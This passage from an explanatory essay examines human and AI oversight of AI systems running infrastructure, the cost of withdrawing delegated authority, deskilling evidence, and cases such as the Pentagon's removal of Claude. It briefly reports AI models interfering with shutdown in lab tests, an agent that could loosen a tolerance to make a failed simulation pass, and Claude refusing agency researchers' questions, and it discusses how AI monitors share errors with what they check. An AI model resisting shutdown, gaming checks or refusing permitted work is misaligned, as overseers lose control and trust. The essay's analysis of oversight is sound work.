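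For infrastructure systems like the region's, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum time per decision. It does require oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could object to 54 seconds per decision. But the region could respond that it has ten trained people, each with a stop button.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that these policies can do harm because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and the person who signed off on a decision can end up with the blame. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

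Article 14 does more than require a human signature, because it at least recognises over-reliance. But telling reviewers about this tendency doesn't show that they can resist it. Planting errors, like the bad timings for the traffic operator, would test whether they can. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so the region should tell reviewers afterwards which errors it planted.

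In the United States, many federal officials want oversight that their agencies have not yet set up. Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a March survey of government technology executives, found that 77% considered oversight frameworks for AI agents essential. Only 20% to 30% had put the more common kinds in place, and 29% had a documented procedure for shutting a system down.

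These figures often appear as shares of agencies, but GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) shows that they come from just over 200 individuals, some of whom may work at the same agency. Many of them had no agents to shut down yet. Only 15% reported agents in full or partial use, and another 22% were running pilots. Even if everyone with a shutdown procedure were in this 37%, about a fifth of the group would still lack one. ServiceNow, which sponsored the survey, has a commercial interest in the gap because it sells software for managing AI agents.

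For critical infrastructure and national security, 79% of respondents said their agencies required a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. This rule would produce the most approval requests, and so the most approval fatigue, even though it sounds like the safest. An agency that follows it needs enough reviewers to read the requests.

### Using AI to check AI

An AI checker can keep up with the system, and boredom doesn't make it less accurate. Suppose that Anthropic's fast filter worked as well on the region's 4,000 decisions as it did on coding. It would flag about 340 harmless decisions a day, plus more than 93% of the dangerous ones. Human reviewers could check all of those in about 28 hours and spend the remaining 32 hours on a random sample of the rest. If they recognised every dangerous decision they read, they would miss less than 7% of them, compared with 82% if they read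 a random 18% of decisions without the filter. The real figures would be worse, but the gap is wide enough that an AI filter would probably still help a lot.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a way to work out how much checking a system needs. Let $\sigma$ be the share of outputs that are right before anyone corrects them, $k$ the share that a checker reviews and $c$ the share of errors it catches in those. The final quality is

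$$\sigma + k(1-\sigma)c$$

To reach a quality target $p$, the checker must therefore review at least

$$k \ge \frac{p-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)c}$$

In Azevedo's example, a system is right 55% of the time and the checker catches 65% of the errors in what it reviews. To reach 80% accuracy, the checker has to review 85% of the output. If the region's system were right 99% of the time, its reviewers caught 90% of errors and the council wanted 99.5% accuracy, the reviewers would have to check 56% of decisions. They could do that for one sector but not for two. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed outputs, so a filter that finds likely errors would reduce the share they need to check.

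The framework also separates the system's own success rate from its success rate after correction, so that people don't give the system more authority for work that reviewers corrected. It calls for the most review on tasks the system gets right about 75% of the time, and less on tasks it nearly always gets right, because reviews there rarely find anything. That makes sense when all errors do about the same harm. It could be a serious mistake for a power grid, where an error on a task the system gets right 99.99% of the time could black out the region. Azevedo tested the framework mainly in simulations, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a control room.

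Any AI checker may also share the errors of the system it checks. Two checkers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions will together miss about 3% if their errors are independent, but 17% if they always miss the same ones. Anthropic's classifier and the agent it checks both run on Claude models. The company hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, but both may still misread the user in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

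DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. In his example, an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, which would hide the evidence that the physics was wrong. A checker from another company would also approve this change if it only tested whether the run had finished.

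A checker can also rely on the same source of information as the system it checks. If a reservoir gauge sticks at "full", the water system will stop pumping, and a checker that reads the same gauge will miss the error, whichever model it runs on. In that case, a second gauge would help the region more than a second model.

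## Why withdrawing authority costs more than granting it

Suppose a reviewer does notice the stuck reservoir gauge, and the example region's water company decides that its own staff should schedule the pumps again. The delegation is formally reversible because the contract lets the company leave at a month's notice, but the company may still be unable to run the pumps itself.

### Four meanings of "reversible"

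People who call a delegation reversible may mean that somebody can switch the system off, or that somebody else can do the work. A water company might have a button that disconnects its AI system within a minute, even though the last engineer who scheduled pumps by hand left two years ago. If a manager presses the button at noon, the pumps keep following the last schedule they received. If the afternoon is hotter than that schedule allowed for, the tanks that supply a hospital could be nearly empty by nine in the evening. The company could have tested the button every week without discovering that nobody was left to schedule the pumps.

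In some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but withdrawing authority from an AI system can be just as hard when it stops on command.

Even an organization with a good fallback needs someone with the power and the motive to withdraw an AI system's authority. The Pentagon had both when it set out to remove Anthropic's Claude. In the example region, the engineers who see the system's faults can't end its contract. The council can, but it has less motive to do so because it has already spent the savings on school repairs.

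The effects of a delegation can also outlast it. If the AI system's schedules made one pumping station look unnecessary, and the company sold the site for housing, rehiring every engineer would not bring the station back. Other effects fade on their own, as when a reservoir that the system drained too far refills over a wet winter.

### What withdrawal costs

The water company first has to hire schedulers. They may need a year of training, during which the company pays for both them and the AI system. If other utilities have also switched to AI, few trained schedulers will be looking for work. This is how the increasing-returns problem affects employers.

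If a water utility takes pump scheduling back from an AI system, the new schedulers it hires will lack local knowledge. The old schedulers knew that one valve sticks in cold weather and that a certain factory uses a lot of water on Monday mornings, but they wrote little of this down. The AI system's logs list every pump it started, but not necessarily why, and the vendor may keep them in a format that only its own software can read.

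The work may also have changed. When people revised the schedule once a day, the company kept two days' water in its tanks. The AI system revises it every ten minutes, so the company cut the reserve to half a day and demolished the spare tanks. Even if the old schedulers returned with their skills intact, a daily schedule would no longer work. The company would have to rebuild the tanks or staff the desk all night.

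Contracts and permissions can also make authority harder to withdraw. The company may owe the vendor a cancellation fee. Its former operators may have let their certificates lapse, and the regulator may want to approve manual control again before it resumes.

The people who benefit from the present arrangement make withdrawal less likely, though they don't make it more expensive. Withdrawal would hurt the vendor, the schools that receive the savings and any businesses whose taxes the region has cut. They know what they would lose, whereas a household that avoids a water shortage because the company withdrew authority in time may never hear about it. Some of their objections are reasonable, since a school that loses the money for repairs is worse off.

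### Do people lose the skill?

Much of the evidence on whether AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for bowel growths called adenomas and removes them before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to spot these growths. The system was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

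In the three months before the AI system arrived, 19 experienced doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In about three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational and compared two periods, so any other change between them could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. He also doubted that doctors with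 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for workload. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination, so patients from the waiting list may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

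With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than the 28.4% before it was introduced. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain this drop. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else, such as workload, may have reduced detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after adjustment.

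Some doctors objected to the word "deskilling". *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), proposed "skill reallocation" instead. On this view, doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and attend more to the rest of the examination, which is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish team replied that it had designed its study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. If doctors find fewer adenomas without AI, withdrawing it leaves patients worse off until the doctors recover the skill. What the doctors did with the attention they saved makes little difference to that harm.

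A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 tested how doctors perform colonoscopies after AI assistance is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI.

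Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors did the unaided examinations while still using AI on other days. But their trial does not rule out some lasting loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. Among inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the months of the trial could have hidden a loss.

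The suggestion also fits poorly with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. Their detection without AI did not decline, although learning could have masked a loss over three years here too. The Japanese team later wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, patients and methods to allow firm conclusions.

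According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a search of the medical literature found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. News coverage has made stronger claims. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports evidence that deskilling has begun in medicine and computer science. Lenharo also cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills, but the survey did not measure their skills.

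Pump schedulers may lose their skills even if colonoscopists keep theirs. The colonoscopists went on examining patients, and the AI only pointed out possible growths. In the example region, the AI system does the whole job, and most of the people who used to do it have left. Trainees may never learn the skill at all. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial which warned that AI could be a crutch for trainees, hiding gaps in their skills until someone removes it. An engineer who joins the water company in its third year with the system would have no manual skill to recover.

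### The cost of links

Links between the region's sectors also raise the cost of withdrawing authority. An AI system that runs both electricity and water can delay pumping whenever power is short. If people take back control of electricity, they need another way to coordinate it with pumping, such as a new data connection, agreed rules and staff to handle exceptions.

Suppose that retaking a sector costs 10 million, plus 5 million for each link to another sector that the system still runs. Once people have rebuilt a link, they don't have to pay for it again when they retake the sector at the other end. Retaking all $n$ sectors therefore costs, in millions,

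$$R_n = 10n + 5\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

| Sectors the system runs | Links between them | Cost of retaking all of them | Cost of retaking electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2 | 1 | 25 million | 15 million |
| 3 | 3 | 45 million | 20 million |
| 4 | 6 | 70 million | 25 million |

Taking back authority over electricity costs 10 million in the first year and 25 million in the fourth, even if nobody has changed the contract. Each time the council extended the system to another sector, it made its first decision more expensive to reverse.

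In the first year, withdrawal costs 10 million, as much as setting the system up did. Withdrawing authority becomes more expensive than granting it only later. If hospital logistics costs as much to connect as water did, the region pays 4 million to add it and 25 million to take it back.

A council that counted this cost might still add hospitals. Doing so raises the cost of full withdrawal from 45 to 70 million. If the council sees a one-in-five chance that it will ever have to withdraw completely, the extra 25 million adds 5 million to its expected costs, which is less than one year's saving from hospital logistics.

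Real links also vary in cost. Leaving out the negligible link between water pumps and traffic signals reduces the total to 65 million. Good standard connections between sectors would reduce it further.

### Systems that nobody would adopt or remove

High reversal costs can keep a system in place after the reasons for adopting it have gone. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the present depends on history as well as current conditions. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observed that firms wait to invest until prices are well above their long-run average costs, and stay in business for long periods while losing money.

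In a hypothetical mine, each tonne of ore costs 100 to dig. For every tonne of yearly output, opening the mine costs 200 and closing it costs 100. At an interest rate of 5%, those one-off costs are equivalent to 10 and 5 a year. By a simple calculation, the owner should open the mine when ore sells for more than 110 and close it when the price falls below 95. At a price of 100, the owner leaves the mine as it is, whether open or closed.

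Dixit (1989) showed in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* that uncertainty about future prices widens the gap. The owner of a closed mine waits for a price above 110, because the price might fall again soon after she has paid to open. The owner of an open mine keeps operating at prices below 95, because the price might recover and reopening would cost another 200. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when the one-off costs were small.

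The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Let $S$ be its yearly saving, $H$ the yearly harm the council expects from it, $R$ the reversal cost and $T$ the number of years the council looks ahead. Leaving aside the cost of setting it up, the system is worth adopting if $H < S$. Withdrawing it avoids the harm but gives up the saving, so withdrawal pays only if

$$T(H-S) > R \quad\Rightarrow\quad H > S + \frac{R}{T}$$

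For electricity alone over five years, the system is worth adopting if the expected harm is below 6 million a year, but worth withdrawing only if the harm exceeds 8 million. For all four sectors, the thresholds are 24 million and 38 million.

Suppose the council learns that the four-sector system does 30 million of harm a year, which is 6 million more than it saves. No council would adopt the system on those terms. But withdrawing it would cost 70 million, while keeping it for five years would lose 30 million, so the council is right to keep it. If the council made a mistake, it was in extending the system earlier without counting the cost of withdrawal.

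The gap between the two thresholds grows from 2 million for one sector to 14 million for four, or from a third of the yearly saving to more than half of it. This fits *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a theoretical paper that found the gap tends to widen as one-off costs grow. The paper also found that firms are more likely to leave a market when changes in conditions last longer. A council should therefore be more willing to withdraw if it believes the harm is permanent than if it expects the vendor's next update to fix it.

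The vendor can also exploit the gap when the contract is renewed. If the electricity system does no harm, the vendor could raise its price by almost 8 million a year before withdrawal became the cheaper choice over five years. An increase that large would cost the region its saving and nearly 2 million more. A rival vendor could limit the increase, but switching to one would still leave the work with an AI system.

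### The value of waiting

If authority is hard to withdraw, the council has a reason to wait before extending the system. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about land. People who build on a wilderness can't restore it if they later learn how valuable it was, but people who preserve it can still build later. Keeping that choice open therefore has value even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment.

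Suppose handing hospital logistics to the system would save 6 million a year, and the harm it would cause there is equally likely to be 1 million or 9 million a year. Other regions already use the system in hospitals, and their results will show which figure is right within a year. The council looks five years ahead, and taking hospital logistics back would cost 25 million.

If the council extends the system now, its average gain is 1 million a year, or 5 million in total. If the harm turns out to be high, the council will lose 3 million a year, but it won't withdraw, because that would avoid only 12 million of losses over the remaining four years. If the council waits a year instead, it will extend the system only if the harm is low. Waiting therefore gives it an even chance of gaining 5 million a year for four years, which is worth 10 million on average.

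Suppose instead that withdrawal were free. The council could then extend the system at once and drop it after a year if the harm was high, which would be worth 11 million on average. With these figures, waiting is better only if withdrawal costs more than 2 million.

The argument for waiting depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone went ahead with the development. If the council can learn about the harm only by running the system in its own hospitals, it learns nothing by waiting and forgoes a year's gain. A trial in one hospital, with the old staff still in practice, would then make more sense. The council would learn little about rare disasters even from a year of results from other regions.

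Officials with short terms may ignore the value of waiting because most of it arrives after they leave. In the hospital example, an official with one year left can expect a gain of 1 million from extending the system now and nothing from waiting. Withdrawal is even less attractive because the whole cost falls on the official who orders it, while a successor gets credit for the benefit. If the four-sector system loses 6 million a year and costs 70 million to withdraw, the region needs nearly 12 years, or about three four-year terms, to recover the money.

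Some officials make the opposite mistake and wait too long. Voters may blame a mayor for a new system that fails but never notice the savings she missed by refusing it, so she may wait even when she has nothing more to learn.

### Does a high reversal cost just mean high value?

One view is that the high cost of withdrawal is a sign of success. Giving up electricity would be enormously expensive for a city, but hardly anyone sees that as a reason to regret adopting it. People reorganised their homes and factories around electricity because it was useful. The region's reversal cost may have grown for the same reason, since the water company would not have demolished its spare tanks if the AI system had scheduled the pumps badly.

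The objection is partly right, because people mostly build around things that work. But it mixes two losses. A city that gave up electricity would mostly lose the benefit electricity provides every year, which belongs in $S$, not $R$. The reversal cost covers only the one-off work of changing back, which can be high even when the yearly benefit has disappeared. Asbestos was a popular building material because it resists fire, until its danger to the lungs became clear. Removing it is so expensive and disruptive that owners often leave it in place, although they wouldn't install it today.

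The two cases differ in whether the region would adopt the system again, knowing what it has learned since. A city would adopt electricity again, so its reversal cost does little harm. For the AI system, that depends on whether $H$ is still below $S$. The treasury can see much of the saving in its budget, but the harm includes unnoticed faults and disasters that haven't happened yet. If ten reviewers have only 54 seconds for each decision, the council may not know whether its system is more like electricity or asbestos.

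## What happened when organisations took functions back

Some organisations that tried to withdraw AI systems found it slow and expensive, as the example region's figures suggest. Others managed it within months, mostly where people could still do the work without much retraining. The largest recent attempt was the US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, which took a little over seven months. Most of the work passed to other AI models.

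### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Claude had been on the department's classified networks since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only advanced AI model there. It mainly summarised large numbers of intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was used more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no connection to weapons. Analysts often used it through the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports and helps commanders choose targets.

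The dispute began over the contract. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* explains that the company wanted to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted Claude for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to remove it. The war with Iran began the next day. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

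The department wanted an AI system with fewer restrictions and was not worried that Claude had too much authority, so it had no particular reason to give the work back to people. In court, it presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Officials disagreed about how hard the removal would be. In February, before the order, a senior official told Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, recalled a "whoa moment" when its leaders saw how dependent they were on one supplier. But once the removal was under way, he expected "minimal" disruption because OpenAI's models were already in place and people would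 use them in much the same way (MeriTalk, *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The two estimates partly cover different work. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. Security approval takes much longer, and staff then have to rebuild whatever they had built around the old model.

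The Reuters report, which Military Times carried, describes prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) in Maven that depended on Anthropic's coding tool. One source said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff deliberately delayed the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to decide whether to move to a rival quickly or leave in a way that would let them return. All of them had sensible reasons to hedge, but doing so slowed the removal.

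One official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search datasets by hand, which they had previously asked Claude to do. The department therefore had a slow human fallback for at least some of the work.

The deadline moved twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). It was originally 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement. A memo of 6 March moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September. The March memo allowed exemptions only for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists". The Air Force took seven weeks after the April memo to issue its own, which was less than a page long.

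In July the Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Many contractors could not easily find out where they were using those products. Software companies subcontract to one another, so a firm can use a program that relies on Claude without knowing it.

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, a department official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in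 operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Both October accounts could be true if the last users stopped in the final days. Michael's claim about Maven is harder to reconcile with the BBC's sources, who described Claude as embedded in that platform. Perhaps Maven's main functions switched early while some users kept older workflows. Branches of the military may also have moved at different speeds. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had said as early as 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven. Nobody has published usage logs that would settle the matter.

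If all use had ended by 5 October, the removal took 220 days, 39 days longer than Hegseth first allowed but much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders mentioned. The department had a head start because in July 2025 it had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. By 1 May 2026 it had also agreed to use models and services from eight others on classified systems.

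It is harder to judge whether the disruption was minimal. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster. A contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither side produced measurements. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and defended the change in public. Most of those who complained did so anonymously and early on, when any new tool would have seemed worse.

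The removal may also be less complete than the October statement suggested. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. In his reply, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain activities and the things Anthropic refuses to do, but not other uses. He may have been thinking of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, which he had described in May as a separate, government-wide matter.

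The lawsuits continue. A California judge ruled against one of the two designations in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case. Contractors who kept the ability to return to Claude will have been prudent if Anthropic eventually wins.

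### A new supplier for the same work

The department returned a little of the work to people, perhaps only for a time, as when an analyst searches a dataset in Excel instead of asking Claude. It passed most of the work to other AI models, such as ChatGPT.

The Pentagon was also giving Maven more to do. More than 100,000 personnel now use the platform (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The uses he listed include logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). An agreement that took effect on 1 October opened Maven to every Marine Corps command. By then, the Marines had replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill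 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Much of this growth may involve information more than control, as it did with Hangzhou's City Brain. An application for filing reports need not decide anything. But habits also changed. One official told Vincent that subordinates had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to the office.

Claude was comparatively easy to replace because it was one component of a larger platform. Another model can read and summarise the same intelligence reports, whereas Maven holds the connections between data sources. To withdraw from Maven, the department would have to revive or rebuild the older systems that Maven replaced and bring back manual reporting. Replacing Claude is little guide to how difficult that would be.

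Returning the analysis to people would be much harder than changing models. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and that AI was doing work that used to take days. If each target took one analyst two days, keeping up that pace by hand would need 2,000 analysts. The department could also take the analysis back from AI and process fewer targets, but commanders would be reluctant to accept that in the middle of a war.

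Replacing a supplier still has some value, since a vendor has less power to dictate terms when it knows its customer can leave. Michael himself called reliance on a single model a mistake. But the Pentagon had unusual advantages, because several rivals sold similar models and the defence secretary was willing to override his own staff. A small water company might find only one product that works with its pumps.

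Changing suppliers also carries a risk. Kahn pointed out that people who have used Claude for months know its typical mistakes. For a while they will look for those mistakes in the work of a new model that makes different ones.

### Elections on paper again

In the Netherlands, machines recorded about 90% of votes by 2006. That October, a campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers showed on television that someone with brief access to a common model could replace its chips and change the results. The group also found that the machine's radio signals could reveal how a person had voted. Weeks before the November election, the government barred another manufacturer's machines because of the same radio problem. Dozens of municipalities, including Amsterdam, had to make other arrangements quickly.

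In 2007 an official commission found that the Netherlands had paid too little attention to the security of its voting machines. In May 2008, about 19 months after the broadcast, the government decided that everyone would vote on paper. Dutch voters have used a red pencil in national elections ever since.

The Dutch had used voting machines for well over a decade, but they could still vote without them. Marking a ballot takes no practice, and volunteers can learn to count votes in an evening. Elections also come months or years apart, so officials could prepare between them, whereas a water company would have to switch systems while still supplying water. The return to paper had drawbacks, because hand counts take longer and people make mistakes in them.

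Germany stopped using voting machines after its Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 3 March 2009 that their use in the 2005 federal election had been unconstitutional. About two million people had voted on them in that election. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. It had no evidence that the machines had miscounted, so it let the 2005 result stand, and it did not rule out every kind of electronic voting. Most Germans were still voting on paper before the ruling, and all of them did in the federal election that September.

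The German court's test made withdrawal easier in one respect, because the court only had to find that ordinary people couldn't check the machine. A council that weighs harm against savings has to show that the harm is large, which is difficult if the system's faults are hard to see. Few AI systems would pass the court's test, and applying it to every pump schedule would rule out much useful software, including software that engineers can check.

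Neither country had delegated any judgement to its machines, because counting votes leaves no room for discretion. The machines were therefore more like the old billing program than the example region's AI system. The two cases show that a public body can remove equipment it has come to depend on, but the region would have to do more than that.

### Throttles, customer service and fraud

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had been transferring control of steering and engine thrust between touchscreen stations on the bridge. They became confused about which station controlled what and believed they had lost steering. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the Navy for poor oversight and training, but it also criticised the touchscreens' design.

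In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with this system. Sailors had asked for them in surveys after the collision. Engineers had to design and test the new controls before fitting them ship by ship, so the first installations were not due until 2020, about three years after the collision. Sailors had been steering the ships all along, so the Navy only had to change an interface, not recover a lost function. Replacing equipment can make a reversal slow even when people still know how to do the work.

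Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as an example of a firm that replaced people with AI and then changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, which lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

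Klarna's recruitment began as a pilot with two people, and the company kept using the AI assistant. That November, it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff. Restoring a human option for customers who wanted one probably improved the service but took little work away from the AI. Klarna could hire easily because it had kept human agents for the harder cases and new agents don't need years of training.

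A Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a system that combined records from different parts of government, such as tax, benefits and housing data, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The law lost its binding effect, and the government chose not to appeal.

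Officials had used SyRI in only a handful of local projects, and its results went to human investigators who already had other ways to find cases, so they could continue without it the next day. The court ruling ended SyRI but did not remove the reasons for combining data. Later that year, the lower house of parliament passed a bill on data sharing between public bodies and private partners, which opponents called "Super SyRI".

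The times in the table start from different events, so they give only a rough idea of which reversals were quick.

| Case | System | Who decided | Time | What did the work afterwards | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Claude | Defense secretary | 7 months from order to reported exit | Mostly other AI models | Rival models, and manual work for some tasks |
| Netherlands | Voting machines | Government | 19 months from broadcast to decision | Paper and hand counting | Yes |
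| Germany | Voting machines | Constitutional court | 6 months from ruling to next federal election | Paper and hand counting | Yes, already in use by most voters |
| US Navy | Touchscreen throttles | Navy | 2 years from collision to decision, then about a year to first planned refit | Sailors with physical throttles | Skills, but no equipment |
| Klarna | Customer service assistant | Chief executive | 15 months from announcement to rehiring | The same assistant, with more people available | Yes, human agents |
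| Netherlands | SyRI | District court | About 2 years of litigation, then immediate | Ordinary fraud investigations | Yes, existing investigators |

### What made some reversals easier

Organisations took functions back fastest where people had never stopped doing the work or could relearn it in hours. In Germany, paper voting was still normal, and the investigators who used SyRI's output had not depended on it. These organisations did not have to recover lost practical knowledge, such as a pump scheduler's knowledge of which valve sticks in cold weather.

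Who made the decision also mattered. The two courts did not have to make up for lost savings or explain a slower service to voters, whereas the example region's council has to do both. The people who sued did not run the systems they wanted removed. But judges can act only if somebody brings a case and the law gives them a ground for it, and no obvious legal right protects a household from a mediocre pumping schedule.

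In every easy case, the system did one job and had few links to other systems. When the Dutch government returned to paper, it did not have to reorganise other services, such as hospitals or traffic. The Pentagon had to find Claude inside other companies' products before removing it, and the work took months of memos and forms even though the replacement models were ready.

A low reversal cost does not by itself lead an organisation to withdraw a system. Klarna could have hired hundreds of people without much difficulty, but it kept using the assistant because it still saved money. By the region's formula, withdrawal is worthwhile when the yearly harm exceeds $S + R/T$. At Klarna the reversal cost $R$ was small but the saving $S$ was large, so the company kept the system and corrected the part that annoyed customers. For the voting machines, both terms were fairly small. The Navy had to pay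 for new equipment, but sailors preferred the old kind of throttle, so it lost little by removing the touchscreens.

This makes it hard to say how much the fallback contributed. Organisations tend to remove systems that are of little value to them, and such systems may also be easier to remove because little else depends on them. Separating the effect of a system's value from that of its fallback would require cases where a very valuable system had a good fallback, or a nearly useless one had none. Klarna is an example of the first, and it chose not to withdraw its system.

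The six cases are also a biased sample, because all of them made the news and in all of them somebody decided to act. Suppose that 100 organisations want to be rid of a system. If 80 decide that removing it would be too difficult or expensive and never try, and 18 of the other 20 succeed, a researcher who studies only the attempts will find a success rate of 90%, even though only 18% of the organisations got what they wanted. A different bias makes withdrawal look harder than it is, because reporters seldom cover a company that quietly drops a chatbot after a disappointing pilot. It is impossible to tell from these cases which bias is larger.

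None of the six cases involved one AI system that controlled several linked sectors. Maven comes closest, since it connects intelligence with logistics and budgets, but it belongs to one department and the Pentagon has been expanding it. So these cases don't show the cost of replacing links between sectors, which was most of the cost of taking back control of electricity in the example region's fourth year.

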